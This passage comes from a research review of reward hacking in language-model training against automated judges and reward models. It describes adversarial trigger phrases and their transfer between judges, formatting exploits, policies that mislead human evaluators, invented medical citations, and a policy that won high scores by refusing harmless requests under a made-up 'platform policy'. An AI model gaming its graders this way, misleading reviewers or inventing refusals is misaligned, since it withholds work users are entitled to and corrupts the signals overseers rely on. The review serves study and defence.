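In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, the policies learned to give empty answers without such preparation. A low natural rate in one small mathematics model therefore doesn't mean that other policies, or longer runs, are safe.

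### Convincing answers without a reference

Fluent wrong answers are harder to notice than empty ones when someone reads the outputs, especially if the judge has no reference and must decide whether a solution looks right. Wang trained small policies on GSM8K with judges of this kind. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge and a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the judge's acceptance rate on test answers rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. A 7-billion-parameter judge did better, with acceptance rising from 47% to 58% and accuracy unchanged.

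In one example, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the wrong total. It had no reference answer, which would have reduced the check to comparing two numbers.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that making a judge without a reference commit to its own answer first cut false acceptances from 71.9% to 1.2%. The judge's answer helps when it serves as the missing reference, against which the judge can compare the policy's answer. This result is compatible with the suspicion that solving the problem leads judges astray, because the judge's answer does harm if the judge evaluates it in place of the policy's.

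### One run out of sixteen

A reference answer does not always prevent this kind of error. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case found by accident during an experiment with four models and four mixtures of training rewards. Of the 16 combinations, 15 behaved normally. The exception trained Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, with GPT-4o grading each answer against the reference.

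This run did too for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, its judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. On HotpotQA it rose from about 30% to about 95%.

Su checked the model at the end of training on a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% of all answers contained the reference answer. Of the roughly 47 answers marked correct, about 40 did not contain it. A correct answer can be worded differently from the reference, but this was rare before training, when only about one in eight answers marked correct lacked the reference. Training had not improved the model's knowledge, since 8.0% of its answers contained the reference before training, slightly more than the 6.7% afterward. Su does not explain why the judged accuracy in this sample is so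 far below the 95% on the training curve.

The judge graded consistently. When Su had it grade the same answers five times, its total varied by about two percentage points, and at least 95% of the answers received the same grade every time. A majority vote would therefore have changed almost nothing.

What had changed was the style. On HotpotQA, 59% of the answers had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented section of "key context", compared with at most 13%. To test whether style alone affects the grade, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to existing answers without changing their content, and then graded them again:

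| Model | Dataset | Before | After reformatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% |
| Exploiting policy | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% |
| Exploiting policy | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% |

Su concludes that GPT-4o scores structured answers higher and that the policy had already found the style GPT-4o scores highest. The second claim fits the HotpotQA result but not the ten-point gain on SimpleQA, although that gain disappeared when a different model did the reformatting. The test also depends on the reformatting not changing the content of the answers. GPT-4o has far more factual knowledge than a 4-billion-parameter model and may have corrected some of them, which would make the effect of style look larger than it is. Even if style accounts for the whole gain, the untrained model's reformatted answers scored only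 17.3% on SimpleQA. The invented context may have raised scores more than the headings did, because it gave the judge apparent evidence for wrong answers.

Su then replaced the long grading prompt, which contained worked examples and many special rules, with five lines asking whether the two answers mean the same thing. The new judge also outputs its most likely verdict instead of sampling one. Su reports no further cases in many later runs, but the problem was already rare. If each run had a 1 in 16 chance of going wrong, the probability of seeing no failures would fall below 5% only after 47 runs.

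## Whether an attack on one judge works on another

Most of the attacks described so far targeted the model researchers used to find them. An attack transfers if it also succeeds against a model it was not designed for. This helps outsiders who cannot query a judge, because they can use their own model to find attacks. Transfer also matters to developers who train a policy with one judge and check it with another, since the check fails if the second judge accepts the same bad outputs.

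How much researchers know depends on which models are involved:

| Attack found on | Tested on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| NLI classifiers | Another NLI classifier | Strong transfer, but mostly away from "entailment" |
| A language-model judge | Other language-model judges | Several studies with very different results |
| A yes/no judge | A reward model that outputs a number | One test on one reward model |
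| A reward model | Other reward models | One study, with little or no transfer |
| An NLI classifier | A reward model | No known test |
| The judge used in training | The judge used in evaluation | Two training studies with mixed results |

There appears to be no published study that tested texts that fool an NLI classifier on a reward model, although this is the test closest to the subject of this report. Transfer between the two is plausible because they have similar structures and weaknesses.

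### Triggers that fool a third classifier

Wallace and colleagues searched for one-word triggers using the gradients of two classifiers, ESIM and the Decomposable Attention model. They then tested the triggers on a third classifier that they had not used in the search. It was a Decomposable Attention model with ELMo added, a pretrained network that gives a word different vectors in different sentences. The table shows the third classifier's accuracy with the five best triggers for each label.

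| Correct label | No trigger | With a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.9% | 0.15% to 1.0% |
| Neutral | 83.0% | 13.6% to 28.9% |
| Contradiction | 85.2% | 60.7% to 70.6% |

The average drop on entailed and contradictory pairs was larger than for either classifier used in the search. But a policy could not exploit most of these errors, because the triggers rarely cause false "entailment" verdicts.

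All three classifiers were trained on SNLI, and the dataset alone is enough to find triggers that work almost as well. Wallace and colleagues prepended words strongly associated with "contradiction" in SNLI to entailed hypotheses. The words "no", "tv" and "naked" lowered the Decomposable Attention model's accuracy on these pairs to 2.3%, 1.5% and 3.8%. Someone with the training data but no classifier could therefore have attacked any of the three.

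### Phrases learned on a small judge

In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) looked for short phrases that raise a language-model judge's score when added to the end of any text. Their search tries every word in an English word list, keeps the one that raises the average score most, then picks the next word the same way. They ran it on FlanT5-xl, a judge with 3 billion parameters, using only 40 summaries or 24 dialogue replies.

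The judge gives each text an expected score,

s = Σ k · P(k)

where P(k) is the probability that the judge assigns to score k. The table shows the average score, out of 5, before and after adding a four-word phrase.

| What the judge scored | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: overall quality | 3.73 | 4.74 |
| Summaries: consistency with the source | 3.88 | 4.35 |
| Replies: overall quality | 2.93 | 4.63 |
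| Replies: continuity with the conversation | 3.02 | 4.32 |

Comparisons were much harder to influence. When FlanT5-xl chose between two texts, the best phrases raised the altered text's chance of winning from 50% to between 51.3% and 57.1%. Raina and colleagues suggest that a phrase can raise a score by exploiting any text the judge misunderstands, but in a comparison it has to work against many different texts.

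They then gave the scoring phrases to Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. The phrases for dialogue continuity worked well on all three judges, but those for summaries had mixed success. The phrases for overall quality transferred less well to the stronger models. Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B were poor judges of summaries even without an attack. Their scores had rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.10 with human ratings of overall quality, compared with 0.53 for GPT-3.5.

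Raina and colleagues did not test the comparison phrases on other judges, so their study shows that comparison protected the small judge but not whether it limits transfer. Stronger attacks can transfer between judges that compare responses. One of these, JudgeDeceiver, optimises text that tells the judge to prefer one response. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on such judges, reports that text optimised on Llama-3-8B succeeded 79% of the time against GPT-4 and 88% against Claude 3 Sonnet.

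GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to shorter phrases, perhaps because the later words of a long phrase depend on quirks of the small judge. Wallace and colleagues found a similar pattern in systems that answer questions about a paragraph. One trigger made one of these systems answer "new york" to "where" questions. Removing some of the trigger's words raised its success rate on a second system from 30.7% to 51.3%, although removing words always made triggers less effective on the system used to find them. Wallace and colleagues chose which words to remove by querying the second system, so this was not a pure transfer attack.

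Attacks that change an answer's style seem to transfer less well. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) rewrote answers with eight kinds of stylistic edit, such as changing the tone or length. Their program uses up to 25 scores from a judge to learn which edits that judge rewards. It raised the score in more than 65% of cases, typically by one or two points on a nine-point scale. However, the most effective edits differed between judges, and a strategy learned on one judge did not readily work on another.

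### Arguments transfer better than altered words

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest comparison of attack types. It covers typed decision models, which answer a question about an input with a probability, a choice or a level instead of text. When such a model gives the probability that a statement about an input is true, its task closely resembles entailment.

Hu and colleagues searched for attacks only on Jev, the best-known model of this kind. They used language models to remove edits that changed the correct answer, which left 5,586 altered inputs for 862 questions. These inputs changed 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions to wrong ones, while repeating an unaltered request gave a wrong answer only 0.17% of the time. The same inputs changed between 34.0% and 51.7% of the correct decisions of eight other models. The table shows some of the attacks separately.

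| Change | Jev | Eight other models |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 24.1% | 6.7% to 12.7% |
| Synonyms | 9.1% | 3.2% to 10.4% |
| A paraphrased sentence | 8.0% | 5.3% to 13.6% |
| Someone's opinion about the answer | 57.5% | 53.8% to 90.8% |
| A flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2% | 55.0% to 96.0% |
| A command to give a wrong answer | 92.0% | 52.8% to 89.7% |
| Extra options that are almost right | 8.3% | 17.3% to 83.9% |

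In one case, a customer asked about virtual cards, and the correct topic was the daily limit. Misspellings, synonyms and a paraphrase didn't change Jev's answer. Adding an argument that the customer was really asking about the account balance did, and Jev gave the new answer with at least 96% confidence.

The misspellings lost roughly half to three-quarters of their effect on the other models. Successful misspellings took a median of 578 queries to find, so they probably exploited details of how Jev processes particular strings. The arguments took a median of 24 queries to find and often worked better on the other models than on Jev. A policy is also far more likely to write an argument than a carefully chosen misspelling.

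The extra options show that an attack that is weak against one model can be effective against another. They rarely fooled Jev but changed 83.9% and 60.6% of correct decisions on two models that choose the option closest in meaning to the input. A policy usually cannot add options to its judge's question, so this attack is less relevant to training.

These results have two limits as evidence of transfer. Hu and colleagues tested the other models only on edits that had been through the search on Jev. Some of the arguments might have fooled those models without the search, in which case the models share a general weakness and the search added little. The figures also count every wrong decision, while a policy needs a particular one. When attacks aimed at a chosen wrong answer, the other models gave that answer between 24.3% and 78.5% of the time.

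### From judges to reward models

Li and colleagues made the only direct measurement of transfer from a yes/no judge to a model that outputs a numerical score. They took strings that had changed the verdict of a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge and gave them to LMUnit-llama3.1-70B, which scores responses from 1 to 5. The test used 100 responses that people had rejected in favour of better ones. The strings raised the share of these responses scoring 4 or more from 37.7% to an average of 80.9%.

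The strings can therefore affect more than a yes-or-no choice. But both models belong to the Llama family, and Li and colleagues tested no other reward model. LMUnit's scores also have a fixed maximum, unlike those of the preference-trained models described earlier, so this test does not show whether the strings could push a score far above that of a good answer.

Bukharin and colleagues found much weaker transfer between reward models. Some of their attacks on the Skywork model weakly affected other models, but attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models. This is consistent with their finding that the two Nemotron models have different flaws.

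However, the method makes transfer unlikely because it favours text that a second reward model scores very low. For attacks on the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the second model was the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, and the attacks failed to transfer to it because training had selected text it scored badly. Attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model used a second model other than the 340-billion-parameter one, so their failure to transfer to the larger model is better evidence that the two Nemotron models have separate weaknesses.

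Bukharin and colleagues also tried TextFooler on reward models, running a new search against each one. This showed that the method can be used on reward models as well as NLI classifiers, but nobody tested whether the edited sentences that fool BERT would also fool a reward model.

### Shared data, shared base models and ordinary language

Shared training data is the best explanation for why the NLI triggers transferred. All three classifiers were trained on SNLI, and word counts from SNLI predicted which words would work. But shared training data doesn't guarantee transfer. Bukharin and colleagues trained an attacker that found bad responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly, even though the two models differed only in the order of their training examples.

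A shared base model can also affect whether an attack transfers. Li and colleagues tested judges on strings found on models from the same family and on strings found only on models from other families. The table shows how often at least one string in each pool caused a false approval.

| Judge | Family | Strings from the same family | Strings from other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | Llama | 99.1% | 30.4% |
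| Qwen3-30B | Qwen | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | Qwen | 4.8% | 1.5% |

The search did not use Omni-Judge, so its 99.1% rate is a transfer result. Its rate is lower in the last column, even though that pool was larger (572 strings instead of 265). Much of the difference probably comes from formatting. About 44% of the strings from Llama models imitated the markers that separate speakers in Llama's chat format, and other model families do not use those markers.

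Qwen3-30B had no such protection, since everyday words from any source could get its approval. Zhao and colleagues' ten hand-picked strings likewise fooled judges from several developers, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. Ordinary language therefore best explains why attacks transfer between unrelated models, and it also fits the success of arguments in *JevAdvBench*. But the explanations overlap, because models from different developers learn from much of the same public text, and none of these experiments controlled for that.

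A failed transfer does not show that a judge is robust. The strings from Li and colleagues fooled General-Verifier on at most 3.8% of prompts in any dataset, but text designed to imitate the layout of its prompt fooled it on 32% of MATH problems. General-Verifier also almost never accepted the ten hand-picked strings in this study, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that judges trained for grading were still noticeably vulnerable to them. This may be because the two groups prompted the judges differently.

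### Checking a policy with a second judge

A second judge is most useful when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If each judge wrongly accepts 5% of ordinary wrong answers, independently of the other, both accept only 0.25% of them. After training against the first judge, however, most of the policy's answers may be wrong ones that the first judge accepts. The second judge still accepts only 5% of these if the exploit does not transfer to it, but might accept 80% if the exploit does transfer.

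Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that an attack on one judge sometimes works on another and sometimes doesn't. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, to score about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict the scores. They then trained policies against the small judges and checked the results with gpt-oss-120b.

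Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Policies trained against judges that scored immediately eventually earned almost perfect scores from their own judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell, and the drop revealed the exploit. Policies trained against judges that had learned to copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning earned high scores from both their own judge and gpt-oss-120b.

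Those high scores went to bad answers. When a user asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B refused, claiming that a "platform policy" forbade writing text. It then announced the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a policy that banned the user's exact request. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs, and all of them followed this strategy. The researchers rewrote the grading prompt several times to warn against it, but gpt-oss-120b still gave high scores.

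The next table compares four kinds of training judge. Agreement with gpt-oss-120b uses a scale on which 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Training judge | Agreement | Did the policy also score well with gpt-oss-120b? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | No |
| Qwen3-4B, learned to reason from rewards alone | 85.1 | No |
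| Qwen3-4B, first copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges make the clearest comparison, because they had the same base model and almost the same agreement with gpt-oss-120b. The exploit transferred only from the judge trained on the larger model's reasoning. A developer who trains a judge on another model's reasoning should therefore not rely on that model for an independent check.

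The policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, so copied reasoning is not the whole explanation. On the creative-writing questions of Arena-Hard-V2, a test in which a judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model, GPT-4.1 scored the policy at 89.6%, higher than Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. On the test's difficult general questions, the policy scored only 39.1%. Another policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult questions. It invented extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. Comparing answers did not protect GPT-4.1 here, although it had protected FlanT5-xl from short phrases.

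Policies trained from two Qwen models did not reach the same level, so the exploit also depended on the starting policy. It appeared only after about 700 to 1,000 training steps, so it might not have appeared in a shorter run. In this case, reading a few answers was a better check than using a stronger judge, because a person would immediately notice the policy refusing harmless requests.

### When a panel rejects what the training judge accepts

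Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show a second judge working better. Their reward comes from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question. A training judge decides which criteria an answer meets. Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same answers against the same criteria. The measure of exploitation is

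E = (weight of newly accepted criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly accepted criteria)

A criterion is "newly accepted" if the training judge accepts it for the current answer but rejected it at the previous check. If the newly accepted criteria have a total weight of 10, and the whole panel rejects some of these with a total weight of 4, E is 40%.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
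|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no clear trend | 19% to 28%, no clear trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. Part of the rise in E may reflect fewer real improvements late in training, which would make random errors a larger share of the newly accepted criteria. But the policy's score on an independent medical test also fell, peaking at step 200 and losing a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving on that test at the end of training.

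The panel can reveal only errors that its members don't share, and they probably share some. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many exploited errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the types of error were nearly the same. Both accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, left a required claim unstated or merely mentioned the right topic. Mahmoud and colleagues do not rule out that the panel makes some of the same mistakes, though it agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

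A panel is also expensive, so they tested a signal that needs no second judge. They showed the policy the rubric, sampled answers, and measured how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without the rubric:

Δ = average of [log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, rubric)]

Here y is an answer written with the rubric in view, x is the question, and each log-probability is an average per token. A value closer to zero means that the policy already writes more as it would if it could see the rubric. Within each of the four training runs, Δ correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a developer who stopped training when Δ peaked would have stopped at about the right time, while the training reward was still rising.

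Neither the panel nor this signal reveals a fault in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model with the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but the same three models preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so the policy could raise its score by adding more. A second judge that uses the same criteria will reward the same behaviour even if it applies them correctly.

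## Why scoring only the final text leaves room for exploits

A more accurate judge removes some, but not all, of the errors that a policy can exploit. Output-level scoring, which gives one score to the finished text, is part of the problem. Training searches for texts that the judge wrongly accepts. The judge may also lack the evidence it needs to tell whether an answer is correct, and its score does not depend on how the policy reached that answer.

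### Training searches for the judge's errors

Developers usually measure a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and a policy gets only 10 of 1,000 hard questions right. On average, the judge accepts 9.5 correct answers and 49.5 wrong ones. The share of rewarded answers that are correct is then

9.5 / (9.5 + 49.5) ≈ 16%

With the same judge and a policy that gets half the questions right, the share would be 95%.

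A low share does not by itself ruin training, since random errors still leave correct answers with the higher average reward. But suppose the 49.5 wrongly accepted answers all begin with the same heading, and the judge accepts any answer that has it. The error rate on these 1,000 answers is unchanged, but an answer with the heading now earns 1, while an ordinary correct answer earns 0.95 on average. The policy therefore does best by always writing the heading. Once it does, the same judge accepts every wrong answer instead of 5% of them.

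Developers would therefore have to keep measuring the judge's accuracy on the current policy's outputs, because those are the texts that earn rewards.

### What a KL penalty does to a rare exploit

A KL penalty limits this search. By the formula given earlier for gibberish, the best policy under the penalty multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the output's average reward and β is the penalty strength, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If β is 0.1 and every accepted answer gets a reward of 1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The table shows the result for an exploit that the judge always accepts, on a hard question and an easy one.

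| | Hard question: before | After | Easy question: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 0.01% | 64% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Correct answer | 0.001% | 6% | 30% | 99.96% |
| Rejected answers | 99.989% | 29% | 69.99% | 0.01% |

The judge, the exploit and the penalty are the same in both cases. The exploit wins on the hard question because it starts out ten times as likely as the correct answer. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, policies likewise exploited their judge only on hard problems.

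Changing β leaves the ratio of exploit to correct answer at ten to one, because both earn the same reward. With β = 0.2, the exploit reaches 1.5% and the correct answer 0.15%. With β = 0.04, they reach about 91% and 9%. Hardening the judge does change the ratio. If the judge accepted the exploit only 10% of the time, then with β = 0.1 the exploit would reach 0.02% and the correct answer 18%.

These figures describe the end point of ideal training. In a real run with 256 attempts per step at questions this hard, the exploit will appear about once every 39 steps and the correct answer about once every 390. A short run might produce neither, but the exploit is more likely to appear first.

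### When very large errors are too common

The calculation above assumes a maximum reward of 1. Reward models trained on preferences have no maximum, so the size of their errors matters as well as their frequency. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that a KL penalty can fail completely if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

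As an example, suppose the starting policy has a probability of 1/t² of writing a text that the reward model overrates by at least t points. It then writes a text overrated by 10,000 points or more once in 100 million attempts. A second policy writes such texts 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward is at least 100 points higher, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is only

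0.01 · log(0.01/10⁻⁸) + 0.99 · log(0.99) ≈ 0.13

If the probability were e⁻ᵗ instead of 1/t², the same change would produce a divergence of about 100, and the penalty could offset the gain. In the heavy-tailed case, a policy can achieve arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily small divergence, even if its outputs are no better on average than the starting policy's.

Kwa and colleagues showed that loosening the penalty does lead to better outputs if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality. They also measured open reward models and found errors that looked light-tailed. The penalty would fail if the errors were heavy-tailed, but they did not observe this failure in the models they measured. The table shows the risk for judges whose reward has a ceiling.

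### A judge that lacks the evidence

A judge can reward truth only if its input contains information that distinguishes true outputs from false ones. Suppose two stories differ only in whether a captain survives. A judge that sees the question and the policy's argument, but not the story, must give the claim "the captain survived" the same score for both stories. More training data would not help, because the two inputs are identical. The judge can still learn what a convincing argument looks like, and the reward then measures how convincing the argument is.

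Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained policies with rewards of this kind. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training on a reward model that imitates human ratings. A policy based on Llama-2-7B answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. One reward model imitated human verdicts on such arguments, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. In a separate experiment, a policy wrote programs and was rewarded if they passed the two simplest tests, out of an average of 34 per problem.

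People then judged the outputs. They had three minutes per question, with access to the story, and ten minutes per program. The false acceptance rate in the last column covers problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate | False acceptance by humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
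| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed. Some policies invented supporting quotations or chose evidence selectively, and the programs became harder to read. Wen and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF can teach a model to mislead people even when developers don't intend it.

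Other researchers later inspected the code for the story questions and found that neither reward model received the story. The policy received only the first few hundred tokens, and according to GPT-4o, 86% to 89% of these shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question, so the policy had little to learn except how to argue well. When the researchers repeated the training, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

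The researchers then changed the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model. Both models received the whole story, a newer Llama model replaced the old one, and the policy reasoned before choosing. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they removed the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. The missing story therefore explains why the policy did not learn to answer correctly, but it does not fully explain the original drop in accuracy, which did not recur in this last test. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retest the other reward model.

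One defence of the original design is that people with little time can't check a long source either. The human evaluators had the story, but reading 5,000 tokens in three minutes would take more than 1,000 words a minute, so they could not have read all of it. The experiments are good evidence about judges that lack the source or the time to use it, but weaker evidence about RLHF in general. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the policy gave more correct answers, and its wrong ones misled people far less often.

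### Correct answers with invented support

A reward that depends only on the answer is the same however the model reached that answer, even when all the evidence is available. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, measured the effect on a medical model based on Qwen2.5-7B. The model searches clinical guidelines, research abstracts and a database of medical facts, then writes an evidence summary with numbered citations, followed by an answer.

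Training began with examples from stronger models, limited to those with correct answers and well-supported evidence. One version of the model was then rewarded for correct answers alone, while another also had to support every claim. A claim counts as fabricated if it has no citation or if none of the passages it cites supports it, so even a true claim from the model's memory counts if it lacks a supporting citation. Completeness measures how well the summary matches claims written by physicians. The safety score comes from 1,000 consultations in HealthBench, a medical test.

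| Training | Accuracy | Fabricated claims | Completeness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 | 50.5 |
| Reward for the answer | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 | 51.3 |
| Reward for the answer and its support | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 | 64.5 |

Rewarding only the answer raised accuracy by five points but nearly doubled the share of fabricated claims. The same happened with a model twice as large, where that share rose from 15.2% to 30.5%.

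In one case, the policy correctly recommended metformin and empagliflozin for a man with diabetes and a previous heart attack. It also wrote that drugs of empagliflozin's type had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The actual reduction was 14%, and the 38% figure was for cardiovascular deaths. The policy had not retrieved the trial and gave no citation for the claim. The policy still earned the full reward because the recommendation was right.

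Chen and colleagues think the policy learned to answer from memory and add the justification afterwards. To test this, they replaced the retrieved passages with passages for other questions or a message that the search had found nothing. The table shows accuracy in each case.

| Training | Normal evidence | Irrelevant evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
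| Reward for the answer | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Reward for the answer and its support | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

When given irrelevant evidence, the answer-only policy lost only 5 points, while the policy that had to support its claims lost 17, which supports the explanation. The second policy's dependence on evidence also makes it 13 points less accurate than the answer-only policy when the search finds nothing. The comparison doesn't show that any particular citation influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can require evidence to support a claim, but can't ensure that the evidence led to the decision.

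A stronger KL penalty would probably not have prevented the rise in fabrication. Chen and colleagues used a very small coefficient, 0.001, but the starting policy already fabricated one claim in six, so even a larger coefficient would have penalized further fabrication only lightly.

### A gate on every claim

To reward support as well as accuracy, Chen and colleagues added an entailment judge. A claim's score is the highest entailment probability among the passages it cites, or 0 if it cites none. The reward is

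R = C · 1[F > 0] + 0.5·F + 0.2·V − 0.1·min(T/8, 1)

Here C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, V is the share of searches that return relevant text, and T is the number of searches. F is the average claim score if every claim scores above 0.7, and −0.5 otherwise. The bracketed term is the gate, which equals 1 when all the claims pass and 0 when any fails, so an unsupported claim cancels the reward for a correct answer.

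Suppose three claims score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. A correct answer then receives 1 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 1.45, before the small terms for searching. If the last claim scored 0.60 instead, F would be −0.5 and the total −0.25. Averaging alone would have lowered the mean only from 0.90 to 0.82.

Removing the gate while leaving the rest of the reward unchanged raised the share of fabricated claims from 4.7% to 12.8%. Removing every term that depended on support raised it to 28.5%, close to the result of rewarding only the answer.

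The sharp threshold also gives the policy a strong incentive to raise the judge's score. Moving a claim from just below 0.7 to just above it can raise the reward by more than 1.5 points, whether the claim has become more accurate or only its wording has changed. A policy might also write fewer claims, since each is another chance to fail. But completeness rose by 24 points over answer-only training, so the policy did not meet the threshold mainly by leaving out important evidence.

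### Checks for gaming and their limits

Chen and colleagues looked for three ways in which the policy might have earned its reward without supporting its reasoning properly:

- Searching for the answer: the policy might put its answer into a search query to find text that agrees with it. The average similarity between queries and answers was 0.41, compared with 0.38 before reward training.
- Vague claims: sentences contained an average of 2.3 specific medical terms, slightly more than the 2.1 for the answer-only policy.
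- Copying: overlap with the best supporting passage, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.31 before reward training to 0.34. In a sample of 50 outputs, 78% combined information from several passages.

These results rule out a large change in average behaviour, like the copying that Pham and colleagues found under another faithfulness reward, but they are weaker evidence against rare exploits. A sentence can contain several medical terms and still leave out a vital warning, and a small rise in average overlap could hide a few outputs that copy nearly everything. Chen and colleagues also did not search for adversarial examples against their entailment judge.

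At a threshold of 0.7, the judge caught 84.2% of the unsupported claims in a set of 200 labelled pairs. At that rate, a summary with one unsupported claim among well-supported ones would pass about 16% of the time, while a summary with three unsupported claims would pass only about 0.4% of the time if errors were independent. The gate is therefore better at stopping summaries with many unsupported claims than those with just one. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold on the same 200 pairs, so the true detection rate may be lower.

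The judge also reads only the first 512 tokens of the evidence, while a search can return five passages of up to 512 tokens each. If the judge receives them as one text, the passage that supports a claim may fall outside that limit. This would mostly cause false rejections.

Independent checks provide the strongest evidence that the policy did more than exploit its training judge. The fabrication figures above come from GPT-5.5, which was not used in training, and physicians agreed with its verdicts on 91.3% of 300 sampled claims. Training with two other entailment classifiers also gave good results, with completeness scores of 79.5 and 80.8. But when Chen and colleagues raised the weight given to support from 0.5 to 1.0, the model began to hedge and accuracy fell to 74.1%, even though completeness rose to 86.2.

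### When an invalid method matters

Some shortcuts to a correct answer are less serious than a false medical claim. A model might recall a formula it should have derived, or guess a general rule from a few cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied science problems that models answered correctly without the reasoning the problems were meant to test. Their automatic detector flagged between 8.2% and 44.1% of recent leading models' correct answers on hard problems, depending on the model.

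These rates are uncertain. In a sample of solutions, experts labelled 35.2% as shortcuts and the detector flagged 32.4%, but it caught only 61% of those the experts had labelled. So about a third of its flags were for solutions the experts considered valid.

Whether a method counts as a shortcut also depends on the purpose of the problem. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size from the number's sixth root and tested nearby numbers until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces the intended derivation. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves that the answer is right, and a user who wanted the factors would have no reason to object.

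Other shortcuts would fail on the next problem. When Ren and colleagues told a model to avoid shortcuts and allowed it to give no answer, its accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%. Most of the lost correct answers had therefore relied on shortcuts, though the instruction also reduced the number of valid solutions. The tests used models that were already trained, so they do not show whether rewarding correct answers had taught the models to use shortcuts.

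### Rewarding each step

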